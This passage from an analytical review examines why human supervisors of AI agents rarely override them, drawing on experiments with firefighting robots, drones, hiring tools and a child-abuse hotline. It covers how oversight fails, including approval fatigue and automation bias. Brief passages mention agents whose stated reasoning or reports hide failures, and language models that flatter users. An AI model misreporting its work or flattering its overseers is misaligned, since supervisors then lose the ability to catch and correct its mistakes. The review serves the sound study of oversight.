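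Participants also rated their agreement with "I felt responsible for the well-being of the victims and fire fighters". This is close to what felt responsibility means, and it is about the people in the building rather than blame. However, it was one of seven statements averaged into the operational control component, so the responses to it can't be seen separately from those about time pressure and discomfort.

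The thesis also gives no responsibility ratings, either in its conclusion or in its chapter on the experiment, which repeats the paper. Verhagen originally planned to interview participants after the simulation to assess how well they understood their responsibility, which could have shown which decisions they thought were theirs. The interviews in the experiment instead asked about their reasons for intervening.

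Without the separate ratings, nobody can tell whether participants who felt more responsible took over more decisions. The published results would fit any of these cases: most participants felt very responsible but held back, most felt little responsibility and held back for that reason, or the few who felt responsible were the ones who stepped in. The ratings could help narrow this down because each participant's answers are linked to a log of what that participant did. But because participants gave the ratings after the mission, they could not show whether the feeling came before the takeover.

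The same gap affects the claim that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when robots explain consequences. The claim is fair as a description of behaviour, since participants took on more decisions. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reminded people of their duty to make things go well, and five of the reasons given in the interviews support this. But a participant who reads that a crew could be hurt may take over because she now thinks the robot is about to make a mistake. That would change her view of the decision without changing how responsible she felt for it.

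### Students in a burning office

Of the 72 participants, 68 were under 35 and 67 had at least a bachelor's degree. They came from the university and the researchers' personal contacts, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a fire officer would behave. An officer might take over more often, out of professional duty or because she sees a danger that the robot has missed. She might also take over less often, because she can tell that the robot is following the guidelines she would have followed.

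The participants varied in their willingness to take risks, their trust in technology and their sympathy for utilitarian ethics, but these traits did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants supervised the robots themselves, so their behaviour is better evidence than answers about an imagined accident would be. Verhagen acknowledges in the thesis that the robots were simplified, that the participants were laypeople and that a single mission of 10 to 15 minutes is too short to show how trust develops. A person who supervised the same robot for months could learn which of its decisions to question, or could stop reading its messages.

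## How often people override AI in other moral decisions

Observing 72 people supervise simulated robots for 15 minutes gives only limited evidence of how often people override AI when someone else's welfare depends on it. Other researchers have counted overrides in decisions about drone strikes, job applicants and children at risk. In most of these cases, the AI only recommends a decision, and people override it by choosing something else. This is easier than taking a decision away from an agent, because the person has to make a choice anyway.

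### Rescue and defence drones

Of these studies, only *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) measured felt responsibility as well as overrides. Its 428 participants, recruited online, played drone operators. Some delivered gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, and the others shot down a terrorist's drone on its way to a football stadium. Each decision offered three locations, and participants knew only how many people were at each one and how likely those people were to be saved or killed. For example, they might have to choose between an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. The first option saves 28 people on average and the other two about 44, but the first is far less likely to save nobody.

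Participants made four decisions with an AI expert and four with a human one, and had 30 seconds for each. In some decisions the expert gave advice, and in others the expert chose a location and the participant could veto it. The experts never proposed a clearly bad option. Half of their proposals had the highest probability of success, and the other half had the best average result. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose a different location from the expert.

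| | First decision | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 52% | 55% | 39% | 38% | 46% |
| Human expert | 50% | 49% | 46% | 43% | 47% |

The safest conclusion from Tolmeijer and colleagues' study is that people overrode the AI about as often as they overrode the human expert, even though they rated the AI as less morally trustworthy. Acceptance rates differed by about one percentage point over all four decisions. The abstract's claim that people accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often is true of the third and fourth. The significance tests are also hard to trust. A six-point gap in the second decision was reported as not significant (p = 0.454), but a five-point gap in the fourth was reported as highly significant (p < 0.001). If 428 people decided with both experts, a six-point gap cannot give a p-value as high as 0.454, so at least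 one of the published numbers must be wrong.

Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to how often participants overrode the expert. But the two versions were very similar, since both started from the expert's option and participants had to pick another if they disagreed. Tolmeijer and colleagues also excluded 47 people who didn't decide in time. When a real supervisor on the loop runs out of time, the agent's choice stands, so including these people would probably have lowered the override rate.

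After each set of four decisions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally responsible each party was for the collateral damage. The human expert averaged 4.39 and the AI 2.64, while the AI's programmer and seller averaged 3.69 and 3.81. Participants rated their own responsibility almost the same with either expert, so when each party had a separate scale, they did not make up for the AI's lower rating by taking more responsibility themselves. This supports the suspicion that people in the bank studies took more responsibility alongside an AI partly because they had to divide it on a single slider. However, Tolmeijer and colleagues had told all participants that they were ultimately responsible, which may have evened out their ratings.

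The experiment could have shown whether people who feel more responsible override more. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt more responsible for an algorithm's outcome were less likely to use it, but they do not report whether this was true of their own participants. They report only that average felt responsibility and average overrides were each similar for the two experts, which could occur whether or not felt responsibility and overriding were related.

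An override rate of 46% is also hard to judge without knowing what participants would have chosen on their own. Someone who ignored the expert and picked a location at random would have differed from the expert two thirds of the time. Some participants who accepted the AI's proposal had presumably reached the same conclusion independently.

### Decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by asking participants for an answer before the robot gave its own. Participants first read a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they then saw eight images of possible targets for about two thirds of a second each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image came back without its mark, and they had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or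 disagreed with their answer, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

The robot disagreed half of the time, at random. It introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decisions were the participant's.

| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification was correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
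| Reversed the decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification was correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants switched both from firing to withdrawing and from withdrawing to firing. They were less willing to change their first answer if they had judged the target to be civilians. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation.

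When the robot disagreed, people overrode it in 38% of decisions about killing in the first experiment and 33% in the second. Over all rounds, they went against its identification only about 21% and 17% of the time, because they almost never changed an identification that the robot had agreed with. Both ways of counting are valid, but the rate over all rounds mostly reflects how often the AI and the person agreed.

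The published figures also allow a rough estimate of whether people resisted the robot at the right moments. In the first experiment, participants seem to have stood by about 47% of their correct identifications and 28% of their incorrect ones. So they had some sense of when they were right, but still abandoned more than half of their correct answers. (The same calculation for the second experiment gives the opposite pattern. That contradicts the paper's own analysis, in which people who had been wrong were more likely to change, so the averages may come from slightly different sets of rounds.)

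Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and in hindsight it clearly was, since the robot's answers were worthless. But participants never learned whether an answer had been right, and on average they were only 55% confident in their own. Those who kept their answer had been more confident (66%) than those who changed it (49%). Holbrook and colleagues did not ask how responsible participants felt, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people who gave in to the robot also felt that the decision was partly the robot's.

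These participants had only just met the robot. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with an adviser, either a humanoid robot or a person. The cadets then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from saving all the soldiers and no civilians (4 million deaths) to saving all the civilians and no soldiers (6 million deaths). The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths and later minimising civilian deaths.

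After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The share who did not change, about half, is not the override rate, because about 12 of the 62 cadets had chosen the recommended option from the start and had nothing to change. Cadets who moved only one step towards the recommendation also counted as having changed. The median answer rose by just one step, from the second option to the third, so most cadets who moved compromised with the adviser rather than obeying it.

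When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer. This dilemma has no agreed right answer, so nobody can say which changes were mistakes. Cadets explained their choices partly by duties of protection and partly by trust in the adviser, but Tossell and colleagues did not measure felt responsibility.

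### Hiring and lending

An AI adviser can also make errors that no single decision reveals. For example, one that prefers white applicants may recommend somebody suitable each time. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct this kind of error. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants to interview. Two qualified applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth was unqualified, and Wilson and colleagues discarded any decision in which a participant chose him.

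Participants had to choose three of the four qualified applicants, so they always chose two of one race and one of the other. Without an AI, they favoured white applicants 49% of the time for high-status jobs and 41% for low-status ones. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate with an unbiased AI. The next table shows what happened when the AI recommended both applicants of one race and neither of the other.

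| Type of job | Race the AI recommended | Participants who favoured the other race |
|---|---|---|
| High status | white | 10% |
| High status | non-white | 9% |
| Low status | white | 15% |
| Low status | non-white | 14% |

Wilson and colleagues also tested an AI whose moderate bias was modelled on how three real language models ranked the same kind of applications. For high-status jobs, this AI favoured white applicants 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. The participants' rate did not differ significantly from the AI's in any moderate-bias condition.

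These are the lowest override rates in any of the experiments, but participants also had the least reason to override in any individual case. Wilson and colleagues had matched the four applicants for quality, so a participant who needed to drop one could reasonably let the AI break the tie. The result was still discrimination, and participants with the extreme AI could have noticed it from a single set of recommendations. Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor could be swayed by them. They were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants. Wilson and colleagues asked participants about the quality and importance of the recommendations but not about responsibility.

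The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment with professionals and found a very different rate. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. The chosen applicants were also paid, so the decisions affected other people, though only by a few euros.

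About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, whichever AI they had, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The paper gives this figure for pairs in which the AI's grades for the two applicants clearly differed, while a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues gives it for the advice as a whole. The EU Policy Lab (2024), which publicised the study for the Commission, concluded that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's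 advice even when following it would pay. Most participants in the study would have earned more by always following either AI.

The professionals overrode the AI 45% of the time, but they did not override the discriminatory AI more often than the fair one. In signal detection terms, they had no detectable ability to tell the advice they should have resisted from the rest. They also overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, including a preference for applicants of their own nationality. They slightly favoured women when deciding alone, neither sex with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. Advice can thus change who gets the job even when people mostly ignore it, if their own preferences are weak.

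The two hiring experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why the override rate is about 10% in one and 45% in the other. One plausible reason is that the professionals could see differences between the applicants in education, income and interview score, and had just written down how much each of these mattered to them. Wilson's participants were given four equally good applicants and had not written down what mattered to them.

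### A child-protection hotline

In all of these experiments, people knew that nobody would die or lose a career because of their answer. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied decisions with real danger, made by call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who choose which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool flags the case as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves.

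The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros where there should have been a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen up to the end of 2017. They left out cases the law required workers to investigate.

Workers investigated 66% of the flagged cases and overrode the tool on the other 34%. They overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, which the tool would not have raised with the correct inputs. The 34% includes these mistaken flags, so the rate for correct flags must have been lower. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that workers investigated 71% of all the cases that deserved a flag, and that this rate hardly varied with the displayed score. If so, workers overrode about 29% of the correct flags.

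Call workers were even better at noticing danger the tool had missed. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When social workers visited the families, they offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. This is good evidence that the call workers had picked out families who needed help rather than disagreeing with the tool at random.

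The hotline's override rate is hard to interpret as a measure of vigilance, for two reasons. First, the county can investigate only a limited number of families, and workers investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after the tool arrived, so they could hardly have accepted every flag without neglecting other children. Second, a "wrong" flag is one that the software calculated from wrong inputs, so knowing whether a flag was wrong doesn't establish whether the child was in danger.

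Workers could also correct for the fault without detecting it. The tool showed them a score without its inputs, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. A worker who judged the case on that information would have gone against the wrong scores more often than the right ones, which is as good for the family as spotting the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked from records and did not ask the workers how responsible they felt.

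### Job centres in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling system to decide what help unemployed people could get. According to GISWatch, which publishes reports on digital rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, the system scored every answer from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's profile. The German research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which reduced their chances of receiving help.

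HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult for clerks to change a person's category, so even if they changed very few, that would be little evidence that they agreed with the system. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change. In the child-protection hotline, workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag, and they still overrode a third of the flags. A requirement like that evidently doesn't stop people from intervening, but a stricter rule can make an override rate useless as evidence of what they think.

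Polish clerks could also influence the result before the system calculated it. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the reform, describes how the ministry advised clerks to hide the list from interviewees to prevent cheating. The clerk then had to choose the answer closest to what the person had said. A clerk who thought somebody deserved more help could have chosen a more favourable answer, and a count of changed categories would not have shown it. A careless or hostile clerk could have chosen a less favourable one.

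### Comparing the rates

Ranking these override rates by size would be misleading because the researchers counted different things. It is more useful to compare what people did with what they would have done without the AI, as the table does as far as the published figures allow. The table omits the Polish job centres, and also the cadets, because some of those who kept their answer had agreed with the adviser all along.

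| Study | What counts as an override | Override rate | Rate if people had ignored the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | choosing another of three locations | 46% | unknown (67% at random) |
| Holbrook and colleagues | keeping to one's first view about killing when the robot disagreed | 38% and 33% | about 100% |
| Wilson and colleagues | favouring the race that the extreme AI did not recommend | 9% to 15% | 41% to 59% |
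| Gaudeul and colleagues | choosing the applicant whom the AI did not prefer | about 45% | unknown (50% at random) |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | not investigating a flagged case | 34% | about 42% |

The last figure in the table is the approximate proportion of flag-worthy cases that workers declined to investigate before the tool existed.

People overrode the AI at nearly the same rate in the drone experiment and in the professionals' hiring and lending decisions, but the similarity means little because one offered three options and the other offered two. The AI evidently had a strong influence on Holbrook's and Wilson's participants and a much weaker one on the call workers, who had years of practice without it and whose decisions affected real children. But the call workers also had better information, so their experience and the real stakes may not explain the difference.

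In the two studies where we can separate the AI's mistakes from its correct decisions, people overrode the mistakes more often but still let more than half of them through. Call workers overrode about 43% of the mistaken flags and 29% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 0.4. In Holbrook's first experiment, people resisted the robot 47% of the time when it was wrong and 28% of the time when it was right, a d′ of about 0.5. Both d′ values rest on rough reconstructions, and the two tasks have little in common.

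The 43% and the 47% are the closest equivalents to the 27% in the firefighting experiment, since all three are hit rates. But a call worker who overrides a flag thinks the tool has the wrong answer. The supervisor of the firefighting robot had to take over decisions that the robot might have made well, because a human ought to make them, and none of the other studies gave people that reason to intervene.

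## Noticing, understanding and being able to act

A supervisor who feels responsible for a decision may still leave it with the agent, because stepping in takes more than a sense of responsibility. In the model of bystander intervention that the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley developed around 1970, a person has to notice an event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility for doing something, work out how to help, and then do it. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* gives reasons not to expect much help even from well-meaning people: most are unprepared, emergencies happen quickly, and intervening can lead to injury or a court appearance.

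Felt responsibility is the third of these five steps. Some people never reach it because they don't notice the event or don't think anything is wrong. Others feel responsible but still don't act. *Empowering bystanders*, which applies the model to bullying at universities, notes that people who lack knowledge or confidence may hesitate "even if they feel responsible". Even someone who knows how to help may lose their nerve at the last moment.

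Latané and Darley were writing about strangers at an emergency, so applying their model to a robot's supervisor is an analogy, not a finding. A bystander happens to be there, while an employer has appointed the supervisor and given her an override button. A bystander may also see that nobody is helping, whereas the supervisor sees a robot that seems to be dealing with the problem. But Gaube and colleagues, starting from theories of perception and judgement, arrived at similar requirements for overseeing AI. In their account, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. She also needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and the intervention has to be feasible. They treat perceived responsibility as one part of willingness.

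A low rate of intervention can come from several modest failures, most of which may have nothing to do with responsibility. Suppose that supervisors get through each of the five steps 77% of the time, provided they got through the ones before it. They would then intervene in 0.77⁵, or 27%, of the cases that call for it, the same rate as in the firefighting experiment. If training made all of them feel responsible, the rate would rise only to 0.77⁴, or 35%. The 77% is hypothetical, and the firefighting experiment did not measure the steps separately.

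### Noticing

People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines the vigilance decrement as a probability of critical errors that grows with time on the task, and describes it as well established for most people. Even a small drop in attention matters over a long run of decisions. A supervisor who properly reads 98% of the robot's messages has a 36% chance of reading 50 in a row without missing any. If she reads 95%, her chance is 8%.

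This kind of fatigue probably explains little of the 27%, because missions in the firefighting simulation lasted at most 15 minutes. It should matter more on a real shift.

Designers may try to keep people attentive by having the agent ask for permission, but frequent requests can make them less attentive. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also warn that people lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on around them, when they switch from doing a task to watching a machine do it. The supervisor of the firefighting robot might read the message about a victim and no longer remember which corridor the crew is in. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and much of their evidence comes from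 older forms of automation. Their evidence on AI agents comes partly from users' self-reports.

Agents that look equally good can also need very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the work with one system and 29.6% with the other. An organisation that chose between them by accuracy alone could unknowingly give its supervisors a third more work. The same paper cites research by Pan and colleagues on 86 systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

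A supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has noticed all of an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote code. The code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the defects that failed the checks, but they often missed the ones that passed while feeling highly confident. Some had run only general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it and misread it.

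If the firefighting robot fails to flag a morally sensitive decision, that decision looks the same on the screen as the choice of a corridor. It is like a silent defect, but it may be even harder to catch, because no test can expose it the way one can expose a bug.

Before this experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Some noticed only afterwards that they had not been checking carefully. One said that an AI's citation of an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it". Another was fully aware of not checking and called it "more of a discipline problem". So a supervisor who overlooks a decision may have decided earlier that it was safe to stop looking. If so, whether she is to blame depends on her reasons for that choice.

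### Recognising that the decision is a moral one

A supervisor can read every message and still mistake a moral decision for a technical one. Bystanders make a similar error when they conclude that nothing serious is happening because the people around them seem calm. The firefighting robot's messages described the decisions it made itself as not sensitive enough to need a human, which may have had the same effect.

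Designers hope that explanations will help supervisors. In the firefighting experiment, people took over more decisions when the robot described the possible consequences, but a chart of what had raised or lowered its score made no clear difference. One plausible reason is that the chart showed how the robot had arrived at its score, while a supervisor deciding whether to take over needs to know what could happen to the victim and the crew.

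Other research gives little reason to expect that explanations help in general. Gaube and colleagues conclude from a review of work on explainable AI that neither explanations nor transparency guarantee that people will understand a system or intervene reliably. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign that an AI was accurate. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. But an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and its report on finished work can hide failures. Reading such explanations carefully may therefore make a supervisor more confident without making them better informed.

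A useful explanation helps the supervisor tell the agent's good decisions from its bad ones, while a persuasive one makes her more willing to accept them all. To distinguish the two kinds of explanation, researchers have to count overrides of good and bad decisions separately. If the agent in an experiment is nearly always right, both kinds will seem to work, because accepting every decision is then rarely a mistake.

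Gaube and colleagues suggest supporting interpretation with training, clear standards for what counts as a problem, and feedback on past outcomes. The first two could work for moral decisions. Feedback is less promising, because people can't tell from a successful rescue whether the robot should have been the one to order it.

### Trust and automation bias

A supervisor who has noticed a decision and understands that lives depend on it may still see no need to act, because she trusts the agent. Dissanayake's interviewees described how this trust grows. One checked the AI's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." People also checked less when little was at stake, they were in a hurry or the task bored them.

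Checking less after a run of good results is reasonable up to a point, since nobody has time to check everything. The trust is justified if the good results came from decisions like the current one. Suppose a robot gets 89 of 90 routine decisions right, but only 6 of 10 morally sensitive ones. A supervisor who goes by its overall record of 95% will hardly worry about the next sensitive decision. Her trust is justified for routine decisions, but she should expect the robot to get four in ten of the sensitive ones wrong.

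People can also trust a system for reasons unrelated to how well it has performed. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that language models side with their users more often than other people would, and that users prefer these models to less flattering ones and trust them more. An agent that keeps agreeing with its supervisor would therefore seem more trustworthy even if it performed no better.

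Too much trust can interfere with noticing a problem or with understanding it. Complacency means that people monitor a system less because it has been reliable, so they miss evidence that something is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output and discount the evidence against it, even when that evidence is in plain view. A complacent supervisor doesn't look at the temperature reading, while a supervisor with automation bias sees that it is too high and assumes the robot has allowed for it. An alarm might help the complacent supervisor, but the other needs a reason to trust her own judgement.

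A common suggestion is to have people decide before they see the agent's proposal, because seeing it first makes them more likely to agree with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Deciding first evidently isn't a complete remedy, since participants in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues gave their own answer first and still usually changed it when a robot disagreed.

Feeling responsible does not necessarily counteract trust in an agent. The health professionals felt very responsible and still deferred to the agent's advice. A supervisor who defers to the robot because of evidence about similar fires has made a considered choice not to act, but if she defers because of its confident wording, she has made a mistake while trying to do the right thing.

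### Knowing what to do

*Implementing Action* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) says that people with emergency training are more likely to help, while others may walk by because they don't know what to do. It adds that nearly everyone can at least phone somebody who does. A supervisor could have a similar fallback, such as a button that pauses the decision and calls an experienced officer. She would then only need to recognise that something was wrong, and the officer could work out what to do.

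The best evidence that this step matters comes from research on cyberbullying. *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying* (2026) tested EmojiGen, an AI tool that helps people respond when they witness bullying online. Participants who used it intervened more often, although their sense of personal responsibility did not rise significantly. The tool supported their sense of knowing how to help, and the paper concludes that such support can partly bypass some steps of the bystander model. Participants were using an AI to intervene, not supervising one, but the result shows that people can intervene more often without any detectable change in how responsible they feel.

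The paper also distinguishes supportive actions, such as comforting the victim, from resistive ones. Supportive actions were more closely associated with personal responsibility, while resistive actions depended more on people's skills and their confidence that they could defend someone. Overriding an agent is more like resisting a bully than comforting a victim, because the supervisor has to oppose something already under way. If the pattern carries over, felt responsibility will predict who overrides an agent less well than it predicts who helps in other ways.

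People who supervise an agent can also lose the skill they need to correct it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. She argued that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen with AI agents, and one of Dissanayake's interviewees already felt that "my coding skills are getting rusty". A firefighter who has led many rescues could probably overrule the robot with some confidence, but a successor who has only watched robots organise rescues may feel just as responsible and not know what to do instead.

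Mitchell and colleagues report that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. An officer who knows house fires well might likewise rely too much on the robot at a battery factory fire, because she would feel competent without knowing enough to catch its mistake.

### Acting in time

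*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested whether time pressure changes moral decisions and makes people rely more on an AI. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies. In a third of the 180 trials, an attack would have put civilians or infrastructure at high risk, while holding fire could have led to harm to allied troops. In the other trials, one choice was clearly right.

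Participants had 15 seconds for half of the decisions and 4 seconds for the other half. They worked with an AI in some blocks and without one in others. The AI gave its recommendation after they looked at the situation but before they decided. After each decision, they saw a picture of the outcome and then rated how responsible they felt, again from −100 to 100.

| Condition | Average felt responsibility |
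|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |
| Without the AI | 75.2 |
| With the AI | 69.1 |
| Morally difficult trials, 15 seconds | 73.8 |
| Morally difficult trials, 4 seconds | 70.3 |

Time pressure and the AI both had small but statistically significant effects on felt responsibility. Having 4 seconds instead of 15 lowered it by about 1% of the scale, and the AI lowered it by about 3%. Participants under the greatest pressure still felt largely responsible. Perhaps they felt slightly less responsible because they had less control, which would be a sensible reaction to having only 4 seconds.

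Participants attacked in 60% of the morally difficult trials, 96% of the trials in which attacking was clearly right and 2% of those in which it was clearly wrong. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of time pressure or the AI on these percentages, but they suggest that the lower responsibility ratings support the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance. The ratings cannot show this, because people can feel less responsible and still reject the AI's advice.

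The percentage of attacks doesn't show whether participants followed the AI more often under pressure either. If the AI recommended attacking in some trials and holding fire in others, participants could have followed it much more often without changing their total number of attacks. Salatino and colleagues would have needed to report how often participants went against the recommendation. The published statistics also imply that the analysis of attacks covered only about 28 of the 36 participants, and the paper doesn't report which participants were missing or how often people ran out of time.

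Two earlier experiments that Salatino and colleagues summarise measured reliance more directly, in tasks without a moral conflict. Rieger and Manzey gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to screen X-rays of luggage. Time pressure made people perform worse, with or without an automated aid, and those who had the aid agreed with many of its incorrect recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. So time pressure probably makes people worse at correcting a machine, even though it hardly changes how responsible they feel.

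A supervisor who has enough time may still judge that intervening isn't worth the effort. *Leader Humility and Taking Charge* describes how employees judge their chances of success and what they would lose by trying before they attempt to change how things are done at work. Employees with a strong sense of duty and confidence in their abilities are more inclined to go ahead. For the supervisor, one loss is the attention she takes away from other victims. Her employer can also make intervening less worthwhile, and Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly.

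A supervisor's chance of success depends on the options available to her. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues showed that an interface can let people reject every action without giving them any way to prevent a crash. A supervisor who has learned that her overrides change nothing may stop using them, however responsible she feels. Some evidence suggests that stepping in can be worthwhile with AI agents that operate a computer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reviews several systems in which people and agents did better together than agents did alone.

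Supervisors can avoid some of the time pressure by acting earlier. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who work with software agents. The developers watched agents as they worked and reviewed the results afterwards, but they also set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent. A fire officer could similarly tell the robot before the mission never to send a crew under a sagging roof, so that she would have fewer decisions to take over in a hurry.

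### How well felt responsibility predicts behaviour

If so many other things affect whether people intervene, felt responsibility should predict their behaviour only weakly. Psychologists have tested this mostly in other areas. Much of the research follows Shalom Schwartz's norm-activation theory, in which people help others if they feel morally obliged to. Schwartz called this feeling an activated personal norm. To feel it, people have to be aware of the need and of the consequences of their behaviour, accept responsibility and believe they are able to help.

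Environmental psychologists have since applied the theory to behaviour such as recycling and leaving the car at home. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give the average correlations. *Twenty years after Hines, Hungerford, and Tomera* (Bamberg and Möser, 2007) used 57 samples, and *A Comprehensive Model of the Psychology of Environmental Behaviour* (Klöckner) used 56, some of which probably overlap with the first set.

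A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that one perfectly predicts the other. To show what the correlations would mean for supervisors, the last two columns of the table assume that people take over 27% of the decisions they should. They split supervisors into a half with a strong feeling and a half with a weak one. The difference between the halves is then

difference = 2r√(p(1 − p))

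where r is the correlation and p is the overall rate, here 0.27.

| What people reported | Meta-analysis | Correlation with behaviour (95% interval) | Takeovers, strong half | Takeovers, weak half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the consequences | Klöckner | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.17) | 31% | 23% |
| Seeing oneself as a cause of the harm | Bamberg and Möser | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.34) | 38% | 16% |
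| Moral obligation to act | Klöckner | 0.32 (0.26 to 0.38) | 41% | 13% |
| Moral obligation to act | Bamberg and Möser | 0.39 (0.12 to 0.61) | 44% | 10% |
| Control over the behaviour | Klöckner | 0.40 (0.29 to 0.50) | 45% | 9% |
| Intention to act | Klöckner | 0.55 (0.47 to 0.63) | 51% | 3% |

Of the factors in the table, felt responsibility has the weakest link with behaviour. Klöckner estimates that it accounts for 1% of the differences in behaviour between people (the square of 0.10), and Bamberg and Möser estimate about 6%. If supervisors were similar, a large gap between feeling responsible and intervening would be normal. Even those who felt a strong moral obligation would let the robot make more than half of the decisions that needed a human.

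Responsibility correlates more strongly with moral obligation (0.48 in Klöckner's data) than with behaviour (0.10). Obligation's correlation with behaviour is 0.32, so if responsibility affected behaviour only through obligation, the expected correlation would be about 0.48 × 0.32, or 0.15, which is within the margin of error of the 0.10 he found. The results therefore fit a chain in which responsibility comes early and its influence weakens at each later step. However, a strict chain, in which general values, beliefs about the environment, awareness of consequences, responsibility and obligation each led only to the next, fitted the data poorly. The order of the steps in the bystander model may be similarly loose. For example, a supervisor might start to feel responsible only once she sees something she can do.

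Habit correlated with behaviour at 0.46, so it predicted what people did much better than felt responsibility did. A supervisor who has left the last fifty decisions alone may leave the next one alone without really deciding to. Klöckner found almost the same correlation between intention and behaviour for frequent actions (0.56) as for rare ones (0.57), although psychologists expect intentions to matter less for things people do often.

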